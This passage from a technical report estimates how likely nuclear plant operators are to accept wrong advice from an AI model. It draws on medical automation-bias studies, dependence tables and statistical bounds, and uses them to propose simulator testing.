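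The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, so an analyst can't use it directly in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the second model errs on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It will then confirm 30% of the first model's errors. If the second model instead erred on 5% of questions, independently of the first, and gave the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both erred, it would confirm about 1.7%. Putting 30% and 1.7% into the formula for d gives 29%, which is between THERP's moderate and high dependence.

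The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Newer evidence comes from narrower tasks and includes package names that all of Churilov's models invented and cockpit errors that Yuan's models shared.

The operator's own belief can also make the model's errors and the operator's acceptance of them less independent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 61 medical cases: alone, after context from an expert, and after deliberately misleading context. As the title indicates, clinicians' input could move the answers in either direction. An operator who already suspects the wrong pipe may phrase the question in a way that leads the model to agree. The mistaken belief then raises both the chance of a wrong answer and the chance that the operator adopts it, so multiplying their averages will underestimate how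 often both happen.

Dependence varies with both the kind of error and the check. The levels below are judgements based on how each error arises, and nobody has measured them.

| Kind | Another model, given the same retrieved passages | Supervisor reading the operator's screen | Supervisor with a separate copy of the current procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Low, if a passage contradicts it | High | Low |
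| Omitted content | High, unless the model has a list of steps | High | Low for a step, moderate for a warning |
| Outdated procedure | Complete, if only the old edition is there | High | Low |
| Slightly wrong number | Low, or moderate if the wrong value is also on the page | High | Low |
| Misread question | High, if the question is ambiguous | Moderate, if the supervisor knows which pipe leaks | Low, if the supervisor knows which pipe leaks |

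A single value of d for "second model checks the answer" would therefore be suitable for fabrications but would badly understate the risk from advice based on a withdrawn edition.

### Evidence on adoption

Without control-room data, the closest evidence for a and u comes from medicine. In a study by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients. On average they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project, and only one physician dealt with all four faulty drafts. Yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. The physicians' editing was the last step before sending, so the two-thirds figure estimates a for a mixture of factual errors and omissions. It does not account for the chance that a patient notices an error afterwards, which would belong to u.

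Reviewers can do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription errors often look wrong, and a doctor who was present knows what was said. An operator usually asks for a pressure limit because they don't know it, so the physicians' two thirds seems the better guide for a plausible wrong answer.

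In several trials, researchers gave clinicians a deliberately wrong diagnosis or rating. In one that Stein describes, medical residents' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) fell from 57% to 48% when researchers set the system to give inaccurate readings. In a randomized trial with written cases across 13 US states, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the biased AI without explanations.

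These falls are averages over all participants, including those who would have been wrong anyway, so they understate how often someone who would have been right gave way. Another of Stein's figures comes closer to measuring this. Across controlled studies of decision support, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting the aid in 6% to 11% of cases. This range can't be used directly for a, because it depends on how often the aid was wrong. If, for illustration, the advice was wrong in 30% of cases and clinicians had first answered 70% correctly, the change was possible in only 21% of cases. A rate of 8% of all cases would then mean that clinicians gave way in 38% of the cases where they could.

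The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger effects. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops combine the loss of good advice with the harm from bad advice. Control-room crews resemble the experienced group, who still misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

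*Black Box Warning* gives a rare pair of figures for estimating both a and u. Clinicians accepted wrong automated readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 25% of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs as a result in 10%. If both percentages refer to all the wrong readings, a was about 0.25 and u about 0.4, so most clinicians who accepted a wrong reading either caught the error later or took no harmful action on it.

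The most useful result for separating the kinds is that physicians gave up correct answers more often when a cited source supported the model's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had answered correctly and the model then gave a wrong answer, the physician kept the correct answer in 92% of cases if no cited source supported the model's answer, but in only 35% if one did. Physicians also adopted 77% of the model's correct answers when a source supported them, compared with 34% when none did.

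If the same holds for operators, a would be about eight times as high for a wrong answer with a matching source, such as a limit of 125 bar linked to the withdrawn edition, as for a fabrication with no supporting source. The true difference is probably smaller. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, and one who already found the answer convincing may have judged the source more generously. The errors also appear to be the model's own, so supported and unsupported answers may differ in other ways. But the direction of the difference agrees with a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to check.

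Other trials are too imprecise to help with these estimates. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased answer from a model, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 6 to 5,868.

Most of these trials planted a wrong diagnosis or category. Under the decision rule, that counts as a fabrication, or as something like a slightly wrong number if the false rating is close to the true one. Biro and colleagues also planted omissions. None of these trials planted a withdrawn procedure or a correct answer to a misread question, so the values of a for those two kinds are inferred.

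### Pessimistic values where data are missing

For now, *PSA Integration* recommends bounding, a form of screening in which the analyst assumes pessimistic values for the assistant's reliability and for automation bias, then checks whether the assistant still brings a net benefit.

The most pessimistic assumption sets a and u both to 1. The estimate for each of the two assistants above then becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.002, or about 0.052, which is worse than the 0.01 for the crew without an assistant. To do better than that crew, an assistant would have to give a harmful wrong answer to fewer than about 0.8% of questions.

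A fair test combines a high failure estimate for the assistant with a low one for the unaided crew. If the analyst is pessimistic about the crew too, and puts its failure rate at 0.06 instead of 0.01, both assistants pass the test.

Testing can give an upper bound for q. If a plant asks its assistant n questions and finds no error of a given kind, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, 300 questions about leaks with no omissions would put q for omitted content below about 1%, and getting below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The questions have to resemble what operators type under pressure, because otherwise the bound applies to an easier task.

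The total error rate alone leaves a wide range for the probability of failure. With the invented values of a × u, an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time contributes 0.001 if all its errors are fabrications and 0.015 if they are all omissions. A cautious analyst who has no breakdown by kind should use 0.015. Sorting a few hundred wrong answers into kinds could lower that estimate without any experiment on operators.

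When the bound is too high to settle the question, the plant can use it to choose which experiment to run first. For assistant A, fabrications make up 0.03 of the pessimistic 0.05. Suppose the plant runs 60 simulator sessions in which the assistant gives a fabricated instruction, and every crew still isolates the leak in time. The chance of failure after a fabrication is then below about 5%, which cuts that part of the bound from 0.03 to 0.0015 and the whole estimate to about 0.023. That is still above 0.01, so the plant would also have to test the other kinds of wrong advice or make them rarer.

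The sessions would have to involve real operators and plausible errors, and 60 sessions is a lot for a simulator study. Twenty sessions with no failures would only lower the upper limit on the failure probability to about 14%. According to Nuclear AI Wiki, credible probabilities require simulator studies. A plant with a small budget could get more data by including more than one kind of error in each session, provided that crews don't learn to expect them.
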